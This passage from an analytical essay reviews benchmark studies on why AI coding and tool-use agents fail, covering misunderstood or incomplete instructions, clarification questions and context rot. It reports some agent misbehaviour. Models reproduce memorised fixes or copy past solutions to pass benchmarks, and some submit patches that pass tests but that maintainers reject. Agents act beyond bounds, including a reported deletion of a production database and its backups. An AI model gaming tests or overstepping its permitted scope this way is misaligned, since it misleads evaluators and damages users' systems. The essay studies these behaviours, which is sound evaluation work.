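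OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models for up to 15 turns per task, varying its approach to draw out anything they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

An agent can also match the tests by luck. The tests that import "get_annotation" also import "get_visibility" from the same file, so an agent could guess the required name by following this naming style. In the mathematical task, an agent that went beyond the request might fix all three bugs and pass, while one that kept to the request would fail.

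Memory can also hide misunderstandings, because a remembered fix shows what the maintainers wanted. OpenAI got Claude Opus 4.5 to recall the lines that developers deleted from the Astropy library so that it would stop automatically converting some table data. This is probably the task from Mehta's experiments in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 added a warning but left the conversion in place in all five runs. A model that remembered the deletion would avoid that mistake without being any better at understanding requests.

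Anthropic disputes that memory explains Mythos Preview's gains. According to *SWE-bench*, another summary of its report, a Claude model estimated the probability that each patch was memorised, looking for copied code and distinctive comments but ignoring similarities that any competent solution would share. The gains remained no matter how strictly Anthropic filtered out suspect patches. This is good evidence that the model really improved, but weaker evidence about how it passed the flawed tasks, because remembering one parameter name can be enough to pass even if the rest of the patch looks nothing like the original.

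### SWE-Bench Pro had the same problem

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended *SWE-Bench Pro* instead. The best score on its 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of that benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, with a researcher making the final judgment, and five engineers reviewed each one separately. The agent-assisted review classed 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while the engineers classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

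We can't subtract that 30% from 100% to get the maximum achievable score, because it includes tasks with tests so lenient that incomplete solutions pass, which inflates scores. Lenient tests were the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agent-assisted review and 9.4% according to the engineers. Without those tasks, the two counts almost agree, at 23% and 25%. The remaining flawed tasks had overly strict tests, requirements missing from the prompt, or prompts that pointed towards the wrong behavior.

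A model that failed all of these tasks would score no more than about 75–77%. The best model scores 80.3%, so it must pass at least 26 to 37 of them. An easy way to pass them was to copy solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models did this.

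OpenAI has a stake in how people read these scores, since its own models are judged by them. However, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, reports that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests. The top of that range is close to OpenAI's count without the lenient tests.

### Hidden requirements and misread ones

A test log may not show whether the agent missed a requirement nobody could have guessed, missed one a careful reader would have worked out, or misread one that was written down.

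Misreading an instruction is a misunderstanding by definition. Missing a requirement that the agent could have worked out from nearby code is usually a misunderstanding too, because that requirement is part of the specification even if nobody wrote it down. It can be an execution error, though, if the agent knew what to look for and searched badly. Failures on requirements that nobody could guess, such as an arbitrary function name, should be left out of the comparison because they aren't evidence about the agent.

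The agents in OpenAI's July audit had access to each project's code, partly because something that looks ambiguous in the prompt may be obvious from how the rest of the project works.

*SWE-Bench Pro* also tests the effect of missing information. As the first section described, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did far worse without the written requirements and interface. GPT-5 went from solving about 189 tasks to 61, and Opus from about 166 to 60. If misunderstanding explained the whole drop, the result would be important for the forecast, because roughly two-thirds of these models' successes would have depended on someone spelling out what they wanted.

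Deng and colleagues blame the drop on narrow tests that reject valid solutions. The example task in their appendix lets us check how far this explanation goes. The task is to add Google Books as a source of book data for Open Library, a website that catalogues books. Six of its requirements illustrate the range:

- A new function must be called "stage_from_google_books". This is the narrow test that Deng and colleagues have in mind, because a user would probably accept another name.
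- A web address must follow an exact format. Deng and colleagues say the agent wouldn't otherwise know it.
- The system may fall back on Google Books only when two settings are both switched on. The problem statement mentions no such limit, so an agent that always used the fallback would be following the statement and still behaving differently from what the developers wanted.
- New source identifiers must be added to a record's existing ones without replacing them. A careful developer might do this unprompted, to avoid losing data.
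- "google_books" must join the list of accepted sources. The problem statement says that records from this source must be processed, and an agent could find the list by reading the code.
- If Google Books returns several matches, the system must log a warning and skip the book. The problem statement already says to return no result in that case, so only the warning is new.

Narrow tests are therefore only part of the explanation, at least for this task. The rule about the two settings changes what the software does, so an agent that guesses it wrong builds something the developers didn't want. A careful agent could largely have met the last three requirements listed here without being told about them.

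The requirements also make execution easier. Four of these six name the file to change, which saves the agent a search through an unfamiliar project. That could matter a lot because Deng and colleagues stopped each run after 50 turns or $2. Some of the lost successes may be runs in which the agent understood the task but ran out of turns while looking for the right place.

This is one example out of 731, so it isn't enough to estimate the size of each effect. Deng and colleagues removed the interface and the requirements together, so we can't tell how much of GPT-5's loss of about 128 tasks came from unfair rejections, wrong guesses or slower searches. Restoring only the interface, which gives the names the tests expect, would help separate these causes. If that recovered most of the lost successes, narrow tests would be the main explanation.

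### Time limits on Terminal-Bench

Time limits cause many of the strongest model's remaining failures on Terminal-Bench. Mythos Preview averaged 82% on version 2.0 with the normal time limits and 92.1% with relaxed ones, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*. If nothing else changed, relaxing the limits removed more than half of its failures.

An agent that succeeds when given more time evidently understood the task. Running out of time is therefore an execution error, unless the limit was unreasonably tight, which is a flaw in the test. Even if misunderstanding caused every failure that remained under the relaxed limits, it would account for only 44% of the failures under the normal limits (7.9 points out of 18). The true share is probably lower, since some of the remaining tasks may be broken, like the three in the previous section that agents mostly failed until the benchmark was revised.

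Removing broken tasks may leave few failures to study. The corrected version of τ-bench's airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used has only 26 tasks, so an agent with 80.8% accuracy fails about five per run. Reclassifying one of those failures would change misunderstanding's share of failures by 20 percentage points.

### Code that passes the tests but that maintainers reject

The remaining failures also don't include tasks that a model passes without doing what the user wanted. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) review several studies of this problem in *Beyond the Leaderboard*. In one reanalysis, an early coding agent's success rate on the original SWE-bench fell from about 12.5% to 4% after corrections for leaked solutions and weak tests.

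METR asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who had written them. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR still found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

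Relaxing the standard made little difference. When METR counted as a success any patch the maintainer thought was more than 80% of the way to acceptable, scores were still about half the automated test scores.

These hidden failures can outnumber the visible ones. Suppose a model passes 800 of 1,000 tasks and maintainers would reject half of its passing patches. It then has 200 visible failures and 400 hidden ones. If misunderstandings cause half of the visible failures and a quarter of the hidden ones, they cause a third of all failures. Their share rises to two-thirds if they cause three-quarters of the hidden ones. Whether misunderstandings dominate can therefore depend on why maintainers reject passing patches, even when the benchmark score is the same.

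METR's maintainers chose from three main reasons for rejecting a patch. One, "breaks other code", is mostly an execution error, since an agent rarely intends to break other parts of the program. Another, "core functionality", covers both patches that don't solve the problem and patches with bugs, so it mixes misunderstandings with execution errors, as the "wrong solution" label in *SWE-Bench Pro* does.

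"Code quality" is the hardest category to classify. It includes verbose code, which is usually poor execution, and code that doesn't follow the project's standards. Those standards are part of the specification, and an agent can usually find them in the surrounding code. An agent that never realised the standards applied misunderstood what the maintainers wanted, while one that knew them but applied them badly made an execution error.

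METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) examines these softer requirements more closely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 tasks from two large projects with high standards and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand, where each patch could have several problems, and judged that none was ready to merge.

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
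|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Inadequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

The softer problems were about as common in patches that passed as in those that failed. This fits the forecast if coding skill does little to help an agent recognise unstated expectations, but the evidence is weak because only four patches passed.

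Some evidence also suggests that the agent recognised those expectations. METR saw it make "decent (although incomplete) progress" on the softer goals. An agent that writes some documentation presumably knows that documentation is expected, so leaving it half-finished looks more like an execution error than a misunderstanding. METR had also refined the agent's instructions about testing its solutions, which makes it less likely that the agent didn't realise testing mattered.

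The newer study suggests that these problems shrink with upgrades. METR found that most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, which fits the earlier evidence that companies' models differ in how they fail. Maintainers' approval rose about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. But that difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best available at release, so it's poor evidence that hidden failures are becoming more common.

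METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and testing this would help show which ones come from misunderstanding. If a model wrote acceptable code once its prompt described the project's standards, its main problem had been failing to infer them. If the code was still verbose and the documentation still incomplete, the model lacked skill or care. Neither study made this comparison, and both gave the agent only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer tells them what is missing.

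## Can agents notice and repair incomplete instructions?

Agents in the last section's coding benchmarks could not ask anyone questions, so an agent that lacked a requirement had to find it in the code or guess. In ordinary work, it could also ask the user. An agent that did this well would avoid many of the misunderstandings that better execution would not prevent. It would have to notice that something was missing, then get the answer from someone who may be busy or may not know.

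Several research groups have tested whether agents notice and repair incomplete instructions by removing part of the instructions from fully specified tasks. Because the researchers know what they removed, they don't have to rely on the trajectory alone to infer why an agent failed.

### How HiL-Bench hides information

Trinh and colleagues built *HiL-Bench* from 150 programming tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro* and 150 database tasks in BIRD, a benchmark in which agents turn English questions into SQL database queries. Annotators planted three to five gaps, called "blockers", in each task. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing information, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" with no time limit defining "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous, such as "countries in the Middle East", which different users would list differently. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern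 California schools that names southern ones.

Annotators rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or by guessing a common default, such as three retries. The answers to the remaining gaps exist only in a hidden record. Automated checks then kept a task only if reference models passed it no more than 5% of the time without a way to ask questions, and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when given all the answers.

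An agent counting quick pit stops might realise that it needs a cut-off for "quick" only after it inspects the database and finds a column of durations. It can then ask a question through the ask_human() tool, which uses a language model to compare the question with the recorded blockers. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise, it returns "irrelevant question". An overly broad question counts as irrelevant, and a question about two gaps gets an answer to only one. A real colleague would probably be more forgiving but wouldn't always know the answer.

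An agent could find most blockers by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues also penalize useless questions. Their score, Ask-F1, combines two measures:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers. An agent that asks five questions and resolves four blockers has 80% precision, 80% recall and an Ask-F1 of 80%. An agent that needs 50 questions to resolve the same four has 8% precision and an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

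### Results with full information and with the option to ask

The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three runs, first with every answer supplied and then with only the option to ask.

| Tasks | Model | Full information | Option to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
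| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Programming | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Programming | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
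| Programming | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

Every model could do most of the tasks when it had the answers, so a lack of technical skill can't explain most of the drop in performance. The two GPT models asked few questions, averaging between 1.0 and 1.8 per task. Gemini averaged 6.6 on the database tasks, but many of its questions were irrelevant.

The drop from 90.7% to 39.3% measures how well agents handle incomplete instructions, not how often they misunderstand people in practice. Trinh and colleagues chose tasks that agents could almost never solve without asking, and excluded gaps that an agent could fill by looking or guessing. The drop would be the same whether such gaps appeared in one ordinary request in five or one in five hundred.

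The drop also looks worse because an agent must resolve every blocker in a task to pass. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers would resolve all four in 14% of runs, and would have about a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three runs. Opus 4.6 scored 39.3% on database tasks, close to that 36%, although it resolved most of the individual blockers.

Agents also failed for reasons other than overlooking a gap. A language model sorted the failures into categories, one of which covered pursuing the wrong objective or making up information. Claude had 20 such failures on database tasks when it could ask for help. In 8 of them, it submitted its answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong. These still count as misunderstandings if Claude filled a gap wrongly, but the skill it lacked was acting on its doubts. In another case, GPT-5.4 was asked to find mentorship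 badges but searched for badges of any kind. It had dropped a word from the request, so a better habit of asking about gaps might not have helped.

### Are newer models better at asking?

Trinh and colleagues' full leaderboard includes two newer models, which makes it possible to compare generations on the same tasks.

| Model | All tasks solved | Programming | Database | Blockers resolved | Ask-F1 |
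|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 1% | 17% | 25% | 34% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 32% | 27% | 53% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 9% | 39% | 49% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 15% | 39% | 50% | 42% |

GPT-5.5 resolved more than twice as many blockers as GPT-5.4, with the same precision. This is strong evidence that this kind of misunderstanding doesn't stay constant while execution improves. But Opus 4.7 resolved almost the same share of blockers as Opus 4.6 and solved no more of the database tasks. Its gain on programming tasks could have come from better coding, since the leaderboard doesn't show how the newer models score when given full information.

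The forecast requires misunderstandings to fall more slowly than execution errors, and these results are compatible with that. The share of blockers left unresolved fell by a little over a third between the two GPT models and by about 2% between the two Claude models. By the earlier estimate from METR's time horizons, execution errors per step fell to a quarter of their initial rate in six months. The comparison is only rough because the two measures cover different periods and tasks.

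Better execution may itself help agents find gaps, given that Opus 4.6 found far more of them when it could explore the database.

### Missing goals, inputs and constraints

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) automates the removal of information from prompts. A language model marks the parts of a prompt that matter and can't easily be guessed, then deletes one or two of them. These parts can be the goal, constraints, inputs (such as which file to use) or context (such as what a piece of company jargon means). Agents then attempt the altered task several times. *LHAW* calls the gap outcome-critical if they always fail, and benign if they always succeed in the same way, because they can evidently infer what is missing.

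Of 233 altered office tasks, 63% were outcome-critical and 6% were benign. These shares reflect deliberate selection, as in *HiL-Bench*. But the results show that agents can work around some gaps without help, which *HiL-Bench* is designed to prevent.

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of 100 tool-use tasks that had been altered to leave gaps in the instructions, and 100% of the originals. It solved 78% of the altered tasks when it could question a simulated user. Asking helped with most types of gap, raising the success rate from 36.7% to 77.5% when a constraint was missing and from 40.8% to 83.7% when an input was missing. Missing context hardly mattered, since Opus solved 91.7% of those tasks without asking.

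In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much less encouraging result for constraints. For each of 48 tasks, they wrote six incomplete versions of the instructions, with the goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or missing. They ran each of five models in each of four harnesses three times per version, for 20,160 runs including those with full instructions. They checked separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it obeyed the user's constraints, including any the instructions no longer mentioned, and counted a run as a success only if it did both.

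Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how the agents would have performed with answers. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result for the same task, model and harness under full instructions. The last column shows this estimate.

| Instructions | Completed | Complied | Success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
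| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | n/a |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the goal was missing, answers would have roughly tripled the success rate. When constraints were missing, agents completed as many tasks as they did with full instructions but never succeeded, and answers would have raised success to only 3.2%. Answers would have barely narrowed the gap in success between ambiguous and missing constraints, from 33.7 points to 33.6.

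Answers would have helped so little because agents hardly ever asked. If the runs with questions were otherwise typical, a gain of 3.2 points implies that agents asked in about 4% of runs with missing constraints. The corresponding figure for missing goals is about 38%. An agent without a goal soon gets stuck, while one that doesn't know about a prohibition can finish the job without noticing a problem.

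The two studies probably disagree about constraints because they count different things as constraints. In *LHAW*, a constraint is often a threshold or filter, such as the definition of a "top" customer, and the agent needs it to produce the right output. In *AM-Bench*, constraints are limits on what the agent may do or access, and the agent can produce the output without knowing them.

The zero for missing constraints may also overstate the problem. In one scheduling task, the version with an ambiguous constraint has tool descriptions that present certain profile tools as resources for submitting the work. The next version also removes the ban on access from the request. An agent would then have little reason to suspect a rule against using those tools, and many careful people would make the same mistake.

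*AM-Bench* offers some support for the forecast, although it compares five models, too few to establish a pattern. The two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Luna, had the highest success rates with full instructions but ranked fourth and fifth on average across the incomplete versions. The estimated answers don't change that order.

### Acting on the wrong target

Wrong guesses do the most damage when an agent can change or delete things. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* describes a 2026 incident at PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly working on a task in a test environment. The instruction didn't confine the agent to that environment, and the agent deleted the company's production database and backups.

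The study behind that paper used 69 server and deployment tasks, each with 32 versions of the instruction. The versions differed in how clearly the user stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and how much harm a mistake could do. The agents ran without anyone confirming their actions. A program compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the wrong thing or done more than necessary.

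Agents overstepped in 27.0–46.3% of all runs, depending on the model and harness, and in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted at all. When the instruction named a unique target, 67.9% of the agents' actions were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 8.6% when it gave only a vague reference that fit several objects.

The contrast shows that agents often guess when they could ask. The study tested only Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, so this may not hold for the strongest agents. DeepSeek-v4 had the highest rates of both correct actions and overstepping, because it acted in 83% of runs and asked a question in only 1.7%.

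Agents asked for clarification more often as the target became less certain, but not as the possible harm increased. They asked less often when the action was stated most vaguely than when it was stated slightly more clearly. The paper suggests that an uncertain target gives an agent an obvious question to ask, such as which of three branches to delete, while a vague purpose or a dangerous setting doesn't.

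### Asking too late, or not at all

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models office tasks with incomplete instructions and recorded whether and when they asked for help. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a session, and Claude halfway through.

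A separate experiment tested whether that was too late by supplying the missing information at fixed points. On short tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, agents solved 78% of tasks when the information came a tenth of the way through, 50% when it came three tenths of the way through, and 39% when it came seven tenths of the way through. They solved 40% without it. Information about inputs lost its value more gradually, perhaps because agents could find some of it themselves.

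In Gulati and colleagues' coding results, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through solved 71% of tasks, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. This contradicts their claim that any answer after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than no answer. Code is often easy to revise, so a late correction can still help. Each of these figures comes from only about 20 combinations of task and model.

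Asking more often didn't guarantee success either. GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as often as Claude but succeeded in 3% of the office sessions, compared with 11% for Claude. The office tasks were hard to execute even with complete instructions, which agents in the timing experiment had when they solved no more than 29% of them.

How often a model asks also depends heavily on its circumstances. On office tasks from the same benchmark, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. The harness seems to matter as well. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness and 10.5% in another. The paper suggests this may be because OpenAI's harness makes asking a more obvious option. In *AM-Bench*, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions in one harness and in 8.5–10.7% in the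 other three. Developers may therefore be able to prevent some misunderstandings by changing only the harness.

### Can developers train agents to ask?

If agents rarely ask questions because training never rewarded asking, a different reward should change their behavior. Trinh and colleagues tested this by using reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, an open model much smaller than the leading ones, on 120 tasks in each domain. The agent gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a new blocker and lost 0.1 for each that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end of the run, it also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found.

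On 30 held-out tasks per domain, the trained model asked more precise questions, resolved more blockers and solved more tasks. Training only on database tasks also improved performance on programming tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty that it can't resolve alone.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Every training and test task contained several blockers, so the model could have improved partly by learning that there is always something to ask about. It was never trained to stay silent when the instructions were complete. The reward was also lenient on weak questions. With 3.8 blockers in an average task, finding one adds about 0.26 points to the final reward, so asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a 15% chance of finding a blocker.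 An agent whose questions were all just above that threshold would ask nearly six useless questions for each useful one. A better test would mix complete and incomplete tasks and check whether the agent could tell them apart.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) took more account of the user when they trained CLARITI, a small 8-billion-parameter model that reads an incomplete bug report and writes questions before a separate coding agent starts work. They first found that failure was most closely associated with missing information about the error itself, such as an error message. They then rewarded CLARITI for questions that were specific to the problem and asked for important details that the report lacked and the user could plausibly provide.

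| Questions written by | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | n/a |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody (complete report supplied) | 41.6% | n/a |

By asking questions, CLARITI made up three-quarters of the drop in success caused by missing information. It solved only three more of the 250 test problems than GPT-5, so its main improvement is that it asked about 40% fewer questions. The training and test problems came from different software projects, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned patterns specific to particular projects.

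The rewards also mattered. Training on example questions alone raised success to only 24.2%. Without the reward for answerable questions, the full method reached only 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing.

CLARITI asks all its questions at the start, which limits it on longer tasks because many of the gaps in *HiL-Bench* appear only after an agent has explored its environment. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also say that it struggles to notice gaps that take a deep understanding of the code to see. Skill at asking questions is therefore hard to separate from skill at the task.

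These results weaken the forecast's third premise, that misunderstandings shrink slowly or not at all. In the earlier example, an agent misunderstood 5% of tasks, and misunderstanding caused 52% of its failures once execution had improved tenfold. Suppose each misunderstanding came from a single gap in the instructions, and the agent resolved 53% of those gaps by asking, as GPT-5.5 did with the blockers in *HiL-Bench*. It would then misunderstand 2.35% of tasks, which would cause about a third of its failures.

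Training of this kind is least likely to help with gaps that agents don't notice, such as the missing prohibitions in *AM-Bench*. Neither training experiment focused on those gaps. If misunderstanding persists as agents improve, it will probably be in work that appears finished but breaks a limit nobody mentioned. Breaking a rule that the user did state is a different problem, because the agent may have understood the rule.

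### What questions cost the user

An agent could avoid more misunderstandings by asking about every doubt, but answering would take users' time and attention. Pu and colleagues measured this trade-off with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 300 runs of tool-use tasks with incomplete instructions. When they told the model that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and reached 64.9% of the tasks' checkpoints. When they told it that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and reached 56.0%. Without asking any questions, it reached 39.3%. Asking 124 questions therefore brought most of the benefit, and asking 142 more added about 9 points.

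Some questions waste the user's time. Only about 37% of the questions from CLARITI and GPT-5 were about information that was missing from the report and that the user could be expected to know. To answer one of GPT-5's questions, a user would have had to work out whether unwanted spaces in a document were explicit characters or came from the typesetting software's internal spacing.

Whether a question is worth asking depends on how likely a wrong guess is, how much trouble it would be to correct, and how disruptive the question would be. The flight agent should ask which London airport the user wants, because a wrong booking could cost hundreds of pounds. It probably shouldn't ask what to name the receipt file, even if there's a fair chance that the user would have chosen a different name. An agent with perfect judgment about when to ask would still misunderstand its user occasionally, but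 mostly about things that are easy to correct. Counting a misnamed receipt and a wrong airport equally would make the agent's misunderstandings look more serious than they are.

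## Does losing track of context keep producing execution errors?

Asking questions can fill gaps in an agent's instructions, but it doesn't help an agent that has all the instructions it needs and loses its place. In a long run, the agent works from a growing history of pages it has read, commands that failed and conclusions it reached fifty steps ago. If that history makes each new step harder, execution errors may persist on long tasks even as agents become very reliable at single steps. The forecast depends on execution errors becoming rarer, so this is the main evidence against it.

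### Execution with a ready-made plan

Sinha and colleagues tested execution with a task that requires no planning or interpretation. The model gets a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn it receives one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the first two words are "apple" (40) and "chair" (−15), the correct answers are 40 and then 25.

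The first tests used open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer directly without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A model with a steady 99% accuracy per turn would do so 86% of the time.

The models looked up words over long runs and added pairs of numbers almost perfectly when they did each task alone. Their accuracy slipped when they had to keep a running total, and it fell faster when they also had to look up each number.

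The decline could come from the context getting longer or from the errors in it. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then measured the model's accuracy on turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the planted errors didn't automatically make later answers count as wrong.

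Both explanations were partly right. Even with a completely correct history, smaller models were less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, which is the effect of length. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, barely declined. But accuracy fell in these large models too as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and after a string of errors another error is a likely continuation.

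Letting the model reason before each answer removed the effect. With thinking enabled, Qwen3 models were equally accurate on turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all correct or all wrong. Training that rewards correct results may have weakened the models' tendency to continue a pattern. The setup also dropped the reasoning from previous turns, so each turn depended less on earlier ones. Telling models to recheck their previous total worked less well because it filled up the context and introduced new arithmetic errors.

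### Have reasoning models overtaken this result?

Reasoning before acting is now standard in leading models, so self-conditioning in its original form is probably a much smaller problem than it was. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a reasoning model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors are equally likely at every step, GPT-5's result implies an error rate of about 0.010% per step. In the earlier example where an agent misunderstands 5% of tasks, that rate is just low enough for misunderstanding to become the main cause of failure on a 500-step task.

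But each step in this experiment is one lookup and one addition, and an agent that browses websites or edits code can go wrong in many more ways. Sinha and colleagues tested resistance to earlier errors only on the Qwen3 reasoning models and only with one word per turn. With ten words per turn, accuracy declined over long runs even when models used reasoning.

They also looked for self-conditioning in other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. About 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores) resembled it. These figures are rough because a note that an agent kept repeating its mistakes doesn't show that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones. The agent may have lacked a skill it needed.

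### Giving up with room to spare

Newer reasoning models still seem to do worse after earlier failures, though the symptom is different. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied context rot, the decline in a model's performance as its context fills up, even below the window's limit. They tested GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 on three sets of research questions that take many searches to answer. They left out closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 because they needed to read the models' reasoning, which developers usually hide.

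As runs grew longer, the models increasingly gave up or offered a wrong answer that they described as uncertain in their reasoning. They did this long before the context window was full. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web research questions, 53.4% of Qwen3.5's runs and 58.2% of GLM-4.7's ended in one of these two ways, and none ended because the agent ran out of turns or context.

Hard questions could explain this, since they produce long runs and agents tend to fail them. Xia and colleagues checked by asking each question five times. Even on questions that a model usually got right, many of its failures were runs in which it gave up or was unsure. They also had a language model mark the steps where the agent was repeating failed attempts or making no progress. Among runs of similar length, the agent was generally more likely to give up in those with a larger share of such steps.

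Telling the agent to keep searching made almost no difference. With up to two such prompts per run, GLM-4.7's rate on BrowseComp fell only from 58.2% to 57.8%.

Giving up is usually an execution error by the separating test, because the agent knows what it is looking for but stops before finding it. In one example from *LOCA-bench* (2026), which lets researchers control how much context a task generates, an agent had to list every product in a shop that met certain criteria. It received a long page of 100 products, none of which qualified, and concluded that no such product existed. The shop had more than 200 products, but the agent never opened the remaining pages.

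However, a long context isn't always a sign of trouble. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) compared the context that successful and failed runs accumulated. On GAIA, failed runs had longer contexts for every model tested, for example 64,700 tokens (words or parts of words) against 45,600 for one version of Qwen. But on SWE-Bench Pro, one version of Gemma used more context when it succeeded (82,200 tokens) than when it failed (72,300). Some programming tasks need a lot of code in view. The comparison also can't show whether long contexts cause failures, because an agent that is already failing tends to keep trying, which adds context.

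A larger input limit may not help much either. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), a small search agent called WebExplorer-8B finished 50.7% of its tasks with a 16,000-token limit and 55.3% with a 64,000-token limit. Its accuracy went from 22.0% to 20.7%, a difference of about two questions out of 150. In the same study, training agents to finish more often shifted their errors from not answering towards search loops and answers based on partial evidence.

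### Carrying errors forward and getting stuck in loops

An early mistake can also do damage simply because later work depends on it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a database agent that builds an intermediate table and forgets to exclude deleted records. Every later calculation uses that table, so all the totals are too high, even though each later step is correct. This differs from self-conditioning, where the model becomes more likely to make new mistakes.

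Looping is a different problem, in which the agent keeps repeating an action that has already failed or that it no longer needs. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, an agent working in an online shop had to report the total of a cancelled order as part of its task. It found the total of $365.42, wrote that it would report it after visiting the video games section, and left the page. It was still moving around the site when it reached the 60-step limit. The agent had understood the question and found the answer, so this is an execution error.

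Some loops begin with a misreading, though. Another agent, also in a simulated shop, had to find out what customers thought of a "brush from sephora". It decided it needed to leave the shop for Sephora's own website and kept retrying an address that didn't work. A judge could reasonably label this failure a misunderstanding, a bad assumption about the environment or a loop.

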